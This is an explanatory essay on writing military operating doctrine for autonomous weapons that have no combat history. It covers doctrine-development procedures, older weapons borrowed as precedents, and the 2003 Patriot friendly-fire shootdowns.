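# Operating doctrine for autonomous weapons that have no operational history

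## What is operating doctrine, and what does it normally rest on?

Operating doctrine is an armed force's authoritative written guidance on how to use a type of weapon or unit, including what the weapon is for, which headquarters controls it and how it works alongside other units. Officers study it and use it to plan and train. They may depart from it when circumstances demand, because doctrine guides judgement and is neither law nor a technical manual.

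Doctrine writers rely mostly on past experience. *Air Force Doctrine Development* (2023), the instruction that governs how the U.S. Air Force writes doctrine, makes "historically proven best practices" the foundation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Development and Revision Process* (2025), which covers doctrine that applies to all the services together, allows a wider range of sources, including validated lessons from training, exercises and experiments as well as from operations. Joint doctrine must also rest on "extant capabilities", meaning things the force already has. A newly delivered autonomous weapon is an extant capability, but it has produced almost no operational lessons, so its doctrine has to draw on other sources.

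### Doctrine and the documents around it

Several other kinds of document deal with the same weapon, and outsiders often confuse them. The Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), a semi-autonomous uncrewed aircraft that the US Air Force plans to fly alongside its crewed fighters, illustrates the differences. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Document | What it settles | What it might contain about the CCA |
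|---|---|---|
| Policy | What the force must achieve, and within what limits | Senior officials must review any version that selects its own targets |
| Concept of operations | How the force could use the system, before experience confirms the idea | Two CCAs fly ahead of each fighter and carry extra missiles for it |
| Operating doctrine | How commanders should use this type of unit | Assign CCAs to a crewed flight leader; plan every mission on the assumption that the data link may fail |
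| Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) | The detailed methods for carrying out doctrine | Spacing between aircraft; the sequence of messages that passes a target to a CCA |
| Rules of engagement (ROE) | When, where, against whom and on whose authority force is allowed | In this operation, fire only inside the named zone and only at aircraft the flight leader has declared hostile |
| Technical manual | How the machine works and how crews maintain it | Start-up checks, fuel limits, fault codes |

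The distinction between a concept and doctrine matters most for an untried weapon. The U.S. Air Force calls concepts "unproven ideas" that need rigorous testing before anyone adopts them, and gives them no authority. A concept should offer a clear alternative to existing doctrine. Parts of it may become doctrine once testers have validated them, the institution has accepted them and the necessary equipment exists. If a weapon enters service before that work is finished, a concept may be the only text available, and a commander who needs guidance now has a strong reason to treat it as doctrine.

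TTPs are less separate from doctrine than the table suggests. The Air Force classes them as tactical doctrine and has specialists in each weapon write the TTPs for it. The 561st Weapons Squadron at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada publishes their work, and the director of operations of the relevant major command approves it. This arrangement depends on having such specialists. Specialists in a new autonomous aircraft may know it only from trials and simulators, without the thousands of flying hours that specialists in a mature fighter have.

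### How a joint publication comes into being

The Joint Chiefs of Staff issued their current procedure for developing joint doctrine in November 2025. A new publication starts as a proposal from a member of the joint doctrine development community. The community's voting members are the Joint Staff, the services, the National Guard Bureau and the combatant commands, which are the headquarters that run US operations in a region or field. The sponsor of the proposal describes a gap in existing doctrine and gets the endorsement of a general, an admiral or a civilian of equal rank. After the Joint Staff's doctrine division checks the case, the sponsor presents it at a planning conference, normally held twice a year, where the voting members vote on it.

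If they agree, the division circulates a program directive, which fixes the scope, table of contents, milestones and responsible organisations. Members have 28 days to comment, and the division and the lead organisations have ten working days to deal with the comments. After a working group meets and the directive is signed, the writing team has 90 days to produce a draft.

Coordinating the draft normally takes another 120 days, half of them for review by the members. Reviewers grade their own comments by seriousness. A reviewer who marks a comment "critical" is threatening to withhold agreement, and a general officer or equivalent has to back the comment in a memo. Acceptable grounds include text that might contribute to friendly fire, text that might violate the law of war, and the omission of an operationally significant topic. A second working group settles the serious comments, usually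 by consensus, though any voting member can call for a vote and a dissatisfied member can appeal as far as the Joint Chiefs. Lawyers and the sponsoring directorate then review the final text. The Joint Staff's director for joint force development signs it, except for the most senior volume, which the Chairman signs.

Revising a doctrine publication nominally takes 300 days, and a new publication follows the same timetable. The count starts when the program directive goes out for comment, so it excludes the time spent assessing an existing publication or waiting for a conference to approve a new one.

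There are two faster ways to change the substance of a publication already in force. In a 100-day change, the authors take 30 days to rewrite a limited passage, and members take another 30 to comment on that passage alone. An urgent change addresses a hazard to personnel, a limitation that harms operations, or a sudden shift in priorities. The division has seven business days to decide whether a request qualifies, and the authors normally have 14 days to draft. Members then have three working days to comment, and a working group must meet within ten working days after that. These steps add up to about six weeks before approval.

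All these figures are targets from a procedure less than a year old, and sponsors can request extensions. Past delays suggest some caution about relying on them. In *Doctrine Next*, a 2013 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, an Air Force doctrine official said that offices had disagreed for four years over whether the definition of "Airman" should include the service's civilians. The dispute held up an entire publication on leadership, because the word was central to it. The Air Force responded by splitting its volumes into parts, so that the rest of a volume could stay in use during a dispute over one definition. Even doctrine finished within 300 days may come too slowly for a weapon whose software changes several times a year.

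NATO members also negotiate allied doctrine, which each nation ratifies. A nation that finds a serious error can refuse to ratify or enter a reservation. The United States opens these negotiations with its own approved joint doctrine, so a thinly supported American passage about a new weapon could enter the doctrine of allies who have never operated the weapon.

### Where experience gets in

Lessons from operations can enter this process at several stages. Before a revision begins, the assessment team may review lessons learned, observations from exercises and experiments, and the plans of the combatant commands. During coordination, a reviewer who wants a substantive change should give reasons, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff say can include historical precedent, lessons learned, objective evidence and logical explanation. After publication, units apply the text and send back recommendations.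 A standing Joint Lessons Learned Program supplies lessons throughout the cycle from a database that covers operations, exercises and war games.

The U.S. Air Force works in much the same way. Its doctrine staff search lessons-learned files from past and current operations when they draft, and they check any text that nobody has reviewed for two years.

All of these routes remain available when the weapon is new, but the evidence they supply is different. An author who claims that a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) can safely fly a mile ahead of its fighter can cite exercises and simulations, and so can a reviewer who doubts it. Because neither can cite a combat engagement, their disagreement is harder to settle.

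The Air Force also has a threshold that could count against giving a new weapon its own publication. Its staff ask whether a proposed topic has too much operational material to fit within existing discussion. A new weapon with little such material may get only a few paragraphs in an older publication on crewed aircraft, and that publication's assumptions may then be applied to it.

### Autonomy belongs to functions

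The usual American definitions come from U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without ..." (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the Pentagon kept its 2012 definition but dropped the word "human" before "operator". A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, engages only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected.

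A second vocabulary describes the person's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervising person stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation. The two vocabularies don't match exactly. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous whether the human is on the loop or out of it. A homing missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft is semi-autonomous, even though the pilot may be unable to call it back.

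In July 2026, with an update to the directive pending, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people routinely conflate it with narrower classes such as semi-autonomous and operator-supervised systems. The article warned that loose terms can lead to dangerous oversights when a force deploys a weapon.

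Autonomy is a property of individual functions, though it is commonly attributed to a whole vehicle. The U.S. Department of Defense's directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous *functions* in weapon systems. It expressly includes armed platforms with a crew aboard or a remote pilot, and it also applies to guided munitions that can select targets automatically. An uncrewed aircraft may navigate for hundreds of miles by itself and still need a person's approval for every shot. A warship with three hundred sailors aboard may carry a defensive gun that, once switched on, finds and fires at incoming missiles. The ship's gun is more autonomous in choosing targets than the aircraft's weapons, even though the ship has a crew. Doctrine for either has to address navigation, target selection and firing separately, because the person's role may differ in each.

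### Three kinds of missing history

"Untried" can mean several things when applied to a weapon. Three cases are common, and each leaves different things unknown.

Sometimes a new platform takes over an old job. Crewed boats have patrolled harbours for generations, so when an uncrewed boat takes over, doctrine writers already know the likely intruders, the distances and the chain of command. They don't know how often the new boat breaks down, what it does when it loses its radio link, or who clears a fouled propeller with nobody aboard. They also cannot be sure how much else the old crews contributed, such as noticing that a fishing boat was behaving oddly, because nobody had a reason to record it when every patrol boat had a crew.

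In other cases engineers give a familiar platform a new autonomous function. Suppose a drone has flown for fifteen years under remote control and then receives software that identifies armoured vehicles and attacks them. Its range, maintenance needs and accident rate are well known. Nobody knows which harmless objects the software will mistake for armoured vehicles, in what weather or terrain it will make those mistakes most often, or whether a supervisor will catch them in time. This gap is easy to overlook because the drone looks the same and has fifteen years of records, although none of them cover the new function.

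The third case is a new combination of many machines. The writers may know a good deal about each aircraft in a swarm, and each may have passed its tests individually, but they do not know how a hundred behave when they share data and divide up targets. One faulty sensor reading might spread through the group, or several aircraft might attack the same target and leave another alone. A supervisor who can follow four machines may lose track of forty. Testers cannot try every possible interaction, because ten machines form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, not counting interactions among three or more.

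Real programmes mix the cases. The CCA is a new airframe, and its pairing with a crewed fighter is a new combination, but some of its work, such as carrying missiles into an air battle, is old. Its doctrine writers have to judge how much history exists for each task, because a single judgement for the whole aircraft would be misleading.

### Doctrine written ahead of experience

Armed forces do publish guidance before they have operational experience to base it on. On 8 April 2025 the U.S. Air Force issued *Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1 Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. According to JBSA News' *Air Force releases new doctrine note on artificial intelligence* (2025), the service described AI as a rapidly evolving field and offered the note as timely guidance on bringing it into its core missions. The note comes from the LeMay Center, which also writes the Air Force's settled doctrine.

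The note does not necessarily have the same standing. The Air Force's 2023 instruction sets out no separate procedure for notes, and the clearest official definition comes from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who describe a joint doctrine note as a short-term bridge over a possible gap, "neither authoritative nor approved doctrine". A joint note is normally due within 100 days. The Joint Staff's doctrine division checks its validity every year, and then may move its content into a full publication or withdraw it if it is no longer valid. This definition covers only joint notes, so applying it to an Air Force note is an analogy, though a close one. If the analogy holds, an officer may take ideas from Note 25-1 but should not cite it as the service's settled view of how to fight.

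The Joint Chiefs' 2025 procedure also allows an ordinary publication to include a "futures chapter", and the Joint Staff soon had an example. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what US forces fire at, but did not publish it. Bloomberg News reviewed the text and reported on it that June, in a story NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future of targeting discusses "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and raises the possibility of completely autonomous ones. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, so by the department's own account the chapter concerns a practice it does not yet have.

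A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision drew on lessons from exercises and wargames and an assessment of the future security environment, among other sources. The spokesperson did not list combat, though the wording does not rule it out. Unlike a note, the chapter is part of an approved publication that also contains procedures targeting staffs follow every day, and readers have to work out for themselves which pages are based on practice and which on forecasts.

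## Which older weapons do doctrine writers borrow from, and how?

Writers who have no combat record for a new weapon usually start from an older weapon that has one. A useful predecessor shares a function with the new weapon, though it may look nothing like it. Jeffrey Caton's survey *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), published by the U.S. Army War College, goes back as far as the Kettering "Bug", an American aerial torpedo of about 1917. Many of the machines on such lists are poor models. Germany built more than 7,500 Goliath mini-tanks in the Second World War, but soldiers steered them by remote control, so they offer little guidance on a weapon that picks its own targets.

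### What each predecessor offers

Mines and torpedoes give doctrine writers examples of limits on where and when a weapon operates. In May 1943 US forces first used the Mk-24 "Fido", an air-dropped torpedo that steered towards the noise of a submarine. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, begins his history of self-guiding American weapons with the Fido in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS. The CAPTOR mine, which the US Navy fielded in 1979, was a torpedo in a capsule, anchored in deep water, with a sonar that ignored surface ships and listened for Soviet submarines. Once the Navy had laid and activated it, the mine could detect, classify and attack a submarine with nobody involved. Work rates the risk of a mistake as extremely low, mainly because the mine would lie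 at a depth with no civilian objects, in waters that friendly submarines would know to avoid.

The 2012 version of the Pentagon's autonomy directive excluded mines, so a writer who looked only at weapons the Pentagon calls autonomous would miss the CAPTOR mine.

Land mines show what happens without those limits. Adam Cook, a US Air Force lawyer, takes the mine as his worst case in *Taming Killer Robots* (2019). He notes that Soviet forces left more than 600,000 mines in Afghanistan, and that they have killed over 23,000 people since 1979. In *Navigating the Minefield* (2025), Colonel Ryan Bell of the US Army applies the lesson to autonomous weapons, calling for strict limits on time and area and for reliable fail-safes. The law of naval war has had a similar rule since 1907, when the eighth Hague Convention banned torpedoes that stay dangerous after they miss.

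The main safeguard with fire-and-forget missiles is that little can change between launch and impact. A pilot who fires an AMRAAM, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, has already chosen the aircraft to hit. The missile then flies about 100 kilometres, thousands of feet up, in a few minutes at most. Doctrine can therefore focus on the decision to fire.

That is no longer enough once a missile has to search. In the early 1980s the US Navy fielded the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which flew to a ship's estimated position and, if it found nothing, searched the area the ship could have reached since launch. Half an hour after launch, a ship with a top speed of 30 knots could be anywhere within 15 nautical miles of where it had been, an area of about 700 square nautical miles. After an hour the area is four times as large, and the missile might meet roughly four times as many other ships. The Navy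 retired the missile without using it in combat.

*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes the British Dual-Mode Brimstone and the Norwegian Naval Strike Missile. The operator assigns the missile a search area, has to assess whether friendly forces or civilians are inside it, and sets limits such as altitude and minimum flight time. Brimstone then looks for armoured vehicles and can reportedly reject buses, cars and buildings. Doctrine writers can take from these missiles the rule that whoever draws the search area is responsible for knowing what is in it.

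Doctrine writers take their model for supervised automatic fire from close-in defences. Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects warships from missiles, checks whether an object is getting closer, whether its path would hit the ship, and whether its speed falls within a set band. These tests are crude, but they work because very few harmless things fly straight at a warship at the speed of a missile. A sailor supervises the gun and can stop it, but supervision offers limited protection. Crews supervising the larger Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems have shot down friendly and civilian aircraft.

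This model is easily applied to weapons it doesn't fit, such as sentry guns. South Korea's Super aEgis II resembles a small Phalanx, but its targets are people, and neither speed nor path distinguishes a soldier on foot from a farmer. The manufacturer, DODAAM, designed it to detect, warn and fire by itself. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards. The company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password and approve the shot, and said that every customer had chosen that mode.

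Many new weapons most closely resemble loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack. Israel developed the Harpy after its 1982 war in Lebanon, where it had used decoy drones and anti-radiation missiles (missiles that home in on a radar's signal) against air defences. A Harpy flies to a set area, switches on its radar-seeking sensor and dives on a transmitter that fits its criteria. Cook puts its search time at up to two and a half hours. Its successors also have a mode in which a person approves the attack. Doctrine writers could usefully borrow the way users divided the two modes by target. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that users seemed to reserve the fully autonomous mode for attacks on air defences and to prefer keeping a person involved in attacks on armoured vehicles.

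The United States developed LOCAAS, a munition that could fly 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers, with no way for an operator to step in. It passed its tests, but Work writes in his CNAS paper that the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially as the search grew longer or wider. A data link would have let an operator intervene, but it would have added cost and given an enemy a new weakness to exploit. The Pentagon did field the CBU-105, a bomb that scatters 40 small warheads, each of which picks its own armoured vehicle. A person chooses the group of vehicles to attack, and under ideal conditions one bomb covers an area of 1,500 by 500 feet around them. The LOCAAS search area was about 2,300 times larger.

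Doctrine writers borrow rules for flying with nobody aboard from remotely piloted aircraft. If the data link fails, the aircraft normally follows a preloaded route, circles while the crew try to reconnect, and then goes home. Controllers separate it from other traffic by assigning routes and blocks of altitude. They also need to know its lost-link route, since nobody can redirect it until the link returns. These procedures cover movement but barely address weapons, because a person normally releases every weapon, so a broken link also prevents the aircraft from firing. Israel's Trophy system, which destroys rockets aimed at armoured vehicles, provides a stricter precedent. Published details suggest that on an uncrewed vehicle it shuts down when it loses contact with the operator.

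A remote crew doesn't guarantee careful identification. Bell points to American "signature strikes", which targeted people whose behaviour fitted a pattern even when nobody knew who they were.

### Borrowing one function at a time

No single older weapon matches a new one in every respect, so it makes sense to borrow by function. This is an analytical method, not any armed force's official procedure, but it lets a reviewer see the reasoning. The writer splits the weapon's work into functions, such as searching, recognising a target and handling lost contact with the operator. For each function, the writer finds the older weapon that did the most similar job and notes the rule its crews followed. The writer then lists the conditions under which the rule worked, including those nobody wrote down because they were always true, and checks which still hold for the new weapon. If a condition no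 longer holds, the rule needs replacing unless a test shows that it still works.

Cook proposes a test for legal reviews that is also a good way to notice when a condition has changed. It compares weapons by how long they can act after a person loses the ability to stop them, the size and type of area they can reach, and how well they discriminate before attacking. A weapon that does badly on one or two of these has to do well on the rest. Land mines do badly on time and discrimination, while the AMRAAM does well on all three. A planned American uncrewed vessel, reportedly able to hunt submarines for 90 days without human contact, falls in between, and Cook suggests that regular check-ins or a smaller patrol area would improve its standing. The factors have no fixed weights, so two reviewers could reach different answers.

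Submarines in the First World War show why the conditions matter. Under the old "cruiser rules", a warship had to stop and search a merchant ship and see its crew to safety before sinking it. Surface warships could do this safely, but submarines were vulnerable on the surface. In February 1915, Germany abandoned the rules and began sinking Allied merchant ships without warning. Bell's main lesson is that nations drop vague restraints under pressure. A narrower lesson for doctrine writers is that forces will probably abandon a rule during the war it was written for if following it puts them in danger.

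The table applies the method to a hypothetical loitering munition. The munition searches a fixed area for up to two hours, uses a camera and machine-learning software to recognise armoured vehicles, and attacks without human approval. The older rules are simplified.

| Function | Older rule | Why it worked | What carries over | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing the area | Artillery: check for civilians and friendly troops, and keep shells out of no-fire areas | Shells land within a minute or two of the check | No-fire areas, as programmed boundaries. The single check before firing does not | How quickly traffic enters the area after the check |
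| Limiting place and time | Mines: record the location, warn friendly forces, switch off after a set period | A mine stays where its crew put it | The time limit. The warning has to cover the whole search area | Whether the munition stays inside its boundary under jamming, and whether it reliably disarms |
| Recognising the target | Anti-radiation missiles: attack only listed types of radar | A radar gives itself away by its signal, and few civilian objects send a similar one | Only the practice of listing permitted targets | Mistakes by weather, terrain, clutter and camouflage |
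| Sharing airspace | Remotely piloted aircraft: keep to assigned routes and altitudes, and obey controllers | A crew can move the aircraft on request | Routes to and from the area. Controllers must keep other aircraft out of the area itself | How far the munition strays during a dive |
| Losing the link | Remotely piloted aircraft: circle, try to reconnect, go home | The aircraft cannot fire without its crew | The flight path. Doctrine needs a new rule on whether the search stops | How soon the munition detects the loss and stops searching |

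The artillery rule transfers poorly to a munition that searches for hours, although both weapons deliver explosives to an area that a commander has chosen. A vehicle travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers less than 700 metres during a shell's one-minute flight, but 80 kilometres during a two-hour search. A bus that was in another district at launch could be under the munition when it attacks, even if the officer who cleared the area made no mistake. Doctrine could shorten the search, require a fresh clearance every few minutes, or confine the munition to places where civilian traffic has stopped. Each option gives up some of the endurance that made the munition attractive.

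A longer search also makes a mistake more likely. Suppose the software mistakes one civilian vehicle in a thousand for an armoured one, and each mistake is independent of the others. If it sees 10 civilian vehicles, the chance of at least one mistake is about 1 per cent. If it sees 500, the chance is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39 per cent. The error rate is the same in both cases, but the longer search creates more opportunities for a mistake, so a test result from a short search can't simply be applied to a long one.

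In the table, the evidence from older weapons is weakest for recognition. The Harpy looks and flies most like the new munition, but its record helps very little here because its sensor performs a much easier task.

### The mitrailleuse and the aircraft carrier

French use of the mitrailleuse in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 is the classic case of copying the wrong predecessor. The mitrailleuse was an early machine gun with a cluster of rifle-calibre barrels, and it fired 100 or more rounds a minute. It weighed about 855 kilograms on its carriage, so it looked and moved like a field gun. French strategists thought of it as a cannon that fired bullets, according to *Bismarck's War*, a London Review of Books review of a recent history of the conflict. *Comparisons of the Armies*, an enthusiast's account, says the army grouped the guns in batteries like artillery because the weapon was new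 and nobody had experience of using it.

That choice wasted much of the mitrailleuse's value. Another enthusiast's history, *Long time no see, Monsieur Reffye!*, says that French commanders fired it at long range, where it was inaccurate. Gunners had trouble correcting their aim because bullets striking the ground a mile away are harder to see than bursting shells. Prussian field guns could also hit a mitrailleuse battery from beyond its useful range. If French planners had considered the weapon's functions separately, they might have used artillery rules for moving and supplying it and infantry rules for firing it. This was less likely because the army kept the gun secret before the war, so few officers could try it out and object.

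Historians attribute the defeat to more than this one error. *The Franco-Prussian War* (2009), a blog essay on Michael Howard's history of the war, describes his explanation as technological and systemic: Prussia had kept up with changes in railways, rifles and artillery, and France had not. However, the French infantry rifle was better than the Prussian one by 1870. The mitrailleuse illustrates how an army can misread a new weapon, but it is poor evidence that better doctrine for it would have changed the result.

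The US Navy handled a similar lack of experience much better between the world wars. Its first aircraft carrier, the converted coal ship *Langley*, entered service in 1922, before any navy had fought a battle between carriers. Officers at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, ran war games with carriers the Navy did not yet own. The Navy also held 21 large exercises at sea, called Fleet Problems, between 1923 and 1940. In the first, a battleship stood in for a carrier and one aircraft represented its entire air group.

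The games suggested that carrier aircraft did the most damage when they attacked in large waves, so a carrier's strength depended largely on how many it could launch quickly. Captain Joseph Reeves took that idea from Newport to the fleet's air squadrons in 1925. He drilled the *Langley*'s crew until they could handle more than forty aircraft, up from about a dozen. In the 1929 exercise, the carrier *Saratoga* left the battleships behind and launched a surprise raid on the Panama Canal. The umpires ruled that the opposing side had sunk her, which showed the danger of operating a carrier with little protection.

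Historians of naval aviation generally credit the Navy's progress with carriers to the exchange between war games at Newport and exercises in the fleet. Players turned an idea into a rule of the game, crews tried it at sea, and the results changed the next game. Umpires still had to estimate what bombs would do to ships, and the Navy had no settled way of operating several carriers together when it entered the war in 1941. But it had officers who had spent years debating the right questions with some evidence to draw on.

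In *Technology and Military Doctrine*, the historian I. B. Holley observes that Germany was developing radar at about the same time as Britain, and that the British advantage came from working out tactics for it and training people to use them. He also shows how an army can lose such knowledge. Edward I of England learned to combine longbowmen with cavalry in his wars against the Welsh and Scots but left no written account. In 1314, under his son, the English lost at Bannockburn to a Scottish army that combined the two more skilfully.

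### Are autonomous weapons new in kind?

All of this borrowing assumes that new autonomous weapons resemble old ones in the ways that matter. Work thinks they do, and argues in the CNAS paper that American forces have used self-guiding weapons safely and reliably for eight decades. In his view, a person makes the key decision by starting the attack, and the weapon may complete the remaining steps alone within set limits. Supervising every step would be impractical, since a single CBU-105 would need 40 operators to watch 40 warheads for a few seconds. He also expects AI to reduce mistakes. According to an analysis he cites, misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan, and people made most of those errors.

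According to Cook, the legal scholars Kenneth Anderson, Daniel Reisner and Matthew Waxman hold that autonomy alone doesn't make a weapon unlawful, and that the same system may be legal in one setting and illegal in another. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher add that even a weapon unable to tell a civilian from a combatant could be lawful in certain places. Human Rights Watch argued instead, in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, that fully autonomous weapons could not comply with the law and that governments should ban them.

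Cook opposes a ban but thinks these weapons are a fundamental departure. They act faster than people can follow, could start fighting without anyone having decided to, become harder to predict as their software grows, and are open to hacking and coding errors. He compares them to the stock-trading programs involved in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent in minutes and investigators could not agree on the cause. The comparison is most persuasive for opposing autonomous forces that react to each other, because no side could discover the outcome through its own tests. It is less persuasive for one munition searching one field. But Cook's test puts old and new weapons on the same scale, with the land mine near the bottom, which suggests that many of the differences are matters of degree.

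Most of the combat experience in Work's eight decades comes from weapons that chased a target or group a person had chosen, or from supervised defences. Among his examples of weapons that searched for their own targets, the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile never saw combat, LOCAAS never entered service, and CAPTOR was kept for a war with the Soviet Union that never happened. This supports his claim that the Pentagon has been cautious, but it is much weaker evidence that weapons of this type are safe in use.

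Learned target recognition widens the gap. Older systems compared what their sensors detected with a library of approved targets, which engineers could read, and did not attack if nothing matched. With machine learning, training fits the software to a large set of examples, and nobody writes down the exact boundary between a tank and a tractor. Engineers have to infer that boundary from tests, and the weapon may still classify an object unexpectedly if the object or its background is unlike the examples. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen described machine learning in weapons as experimental because it was hard to predict. The technology has advanced a great deal since then, but a doctrine writer still needs evidence that a particular system is predictable in a particular place. Work concedes part of this when he warns commanders about AI's "brittleness" in unexpected circumstances.

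Boulanin and Verbruggen found that the performance of older recognition systems fell rapidly in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. So even before machine learning, a good record at sea was not strong evidence that a system would work well in a town.

Whether the analogy holds therefore depends on what kept the older weapon safe. The CAPTOR mine relied on deep water and known minefields, and much of that protection would remain if engineers gave it learned software, provided it still ignored surface ships. A munition that searches for vehicles on a busy road has no such protection, so its safety depends almost entirely on how well it recognises them. Its doctrine can borrow a boundary and a time limit from the mine, but the rules for when to trust its recognition software have to come from testing that software in similar surroundings.

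## What do the Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns show about borrowed doctrine?

Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, took part of its software from an older weapon. In its semi-automatic mode an operator has to authorise each launch, and in its automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, recalls in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that one of the manufacturer's engineers told him the logic for automatic mode came from Safeguard, the first operational American system for shooting down ballistic missiles, deployed briefly in the 1970s.

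Safeguard was meant to fight the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where there would be little friendly traffic to hit and hesitation could be disastrous. Patriot works lower down, in air that it shares with airliners and friendly aircraft. The Army seems to have recognised this difference at first, because its guidance when Patriot entered service in January 1984 was not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic because ballistic-missile engagements moved too fast for them to control step by step. Despite anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, Hawley writes, the Army came home "very full of itself" about Patriot and began to rely on automatic mode more than its record justified.

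### Three incidents in eleven days

By the March 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's assigned job was to stop ballistic missiles. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which gives the Pentagon independent advice, counted up to 40 American Patriot fire units in the war and 22 from four allied countries. The units had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles.

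At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their display that wrongly identified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and got no reply. They fired, killing the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams.

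The RAF's board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide and had followed the self-defence rules of engagement, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). Hawley gives the time as less than 10 seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), but the two figures may measure different parts of the engagement. The British summary doesn't name the engagement mode. It calls the battery "autonomous", but only in the sense that it was operating without a direct link to its battalion headquarters.

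US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder. Its investigators found no negligence by the crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the transponder was faulty, but it also listed the Patriot's classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training as contributory factors.

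On 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile and damaged the radar, according to Central Command, cited in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Nobody was hurt. The Defense Science Board says the target was "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system", but its public summary omits how the battery classified the F-16 and how long anyone had to react. The Washington Post, quoted in *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces Again* (2003), reported that the battery had apparently prepared to fire. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims that the crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the system on automatic. That would mean nobody was supervising it, but StrategyPage is a weak source for such an important detail.

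Allied pilots had reason to be nervous about the Patriot. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the air-power analyst Benjamin Lambeth on crews who dropped chaff, manoeuvred hard and called radar-control aircraft to make a Patriot break its lock.

On 2 April a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy as he flew his F/A-18 back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. After the Tornado's loss, commanders had left batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby as a safeguard, so the system could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. In Hawley's account, the system then reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators later traced to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but because the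 batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and picked up White's aircraft.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different account from Central Command. One battery mistook the aircraft itself for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also identified the aircraft as a missile. Each report made the others more convincing, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The accounts disagree about whether the radars were following a real aircraft and whether anyone deliberately ordered a launch. In either case, the second battery's agreement was weaker confirmation than it seemed, because both batteries used the same kind of equipment and could make the same error.

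Central Command disciplined no one. Hawley says an Army board had recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, which Hawley thought unfair because the crews had done what they were trained to do.

The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that approval would often come too late to stop a ballistic missile, so the order effectively removed Patriot from the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the restriction might have done.

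### Procedures for a heavier attack

The Defense Science Board described Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic and said that operators had learned to trust the software. It thought such a design would be needed against heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq, Patriot crews engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1, though these figures give about 4,600 to 1. Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information counted 23 Iraqi launches in the Army's own report, according to *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003). By that count, friendly sorties still outnumbered missiles by almost 1,800 to 1.

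That ratio changes how likely an alarm is to be right. If software detects every real missile but mistakes one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, the expected number of false alarms in an attack by 500 missiles, with 1,000 friendly sorties in the air, is 0.1. A crew that believes every alarm will almost always be right. With nine missiles and 41,000 sorties, the same software produces about four false alarms and nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms are wrong. The error rate is invented, but the example shows why trusting the same software can be a sound rule in one war and a dangerous one in another.

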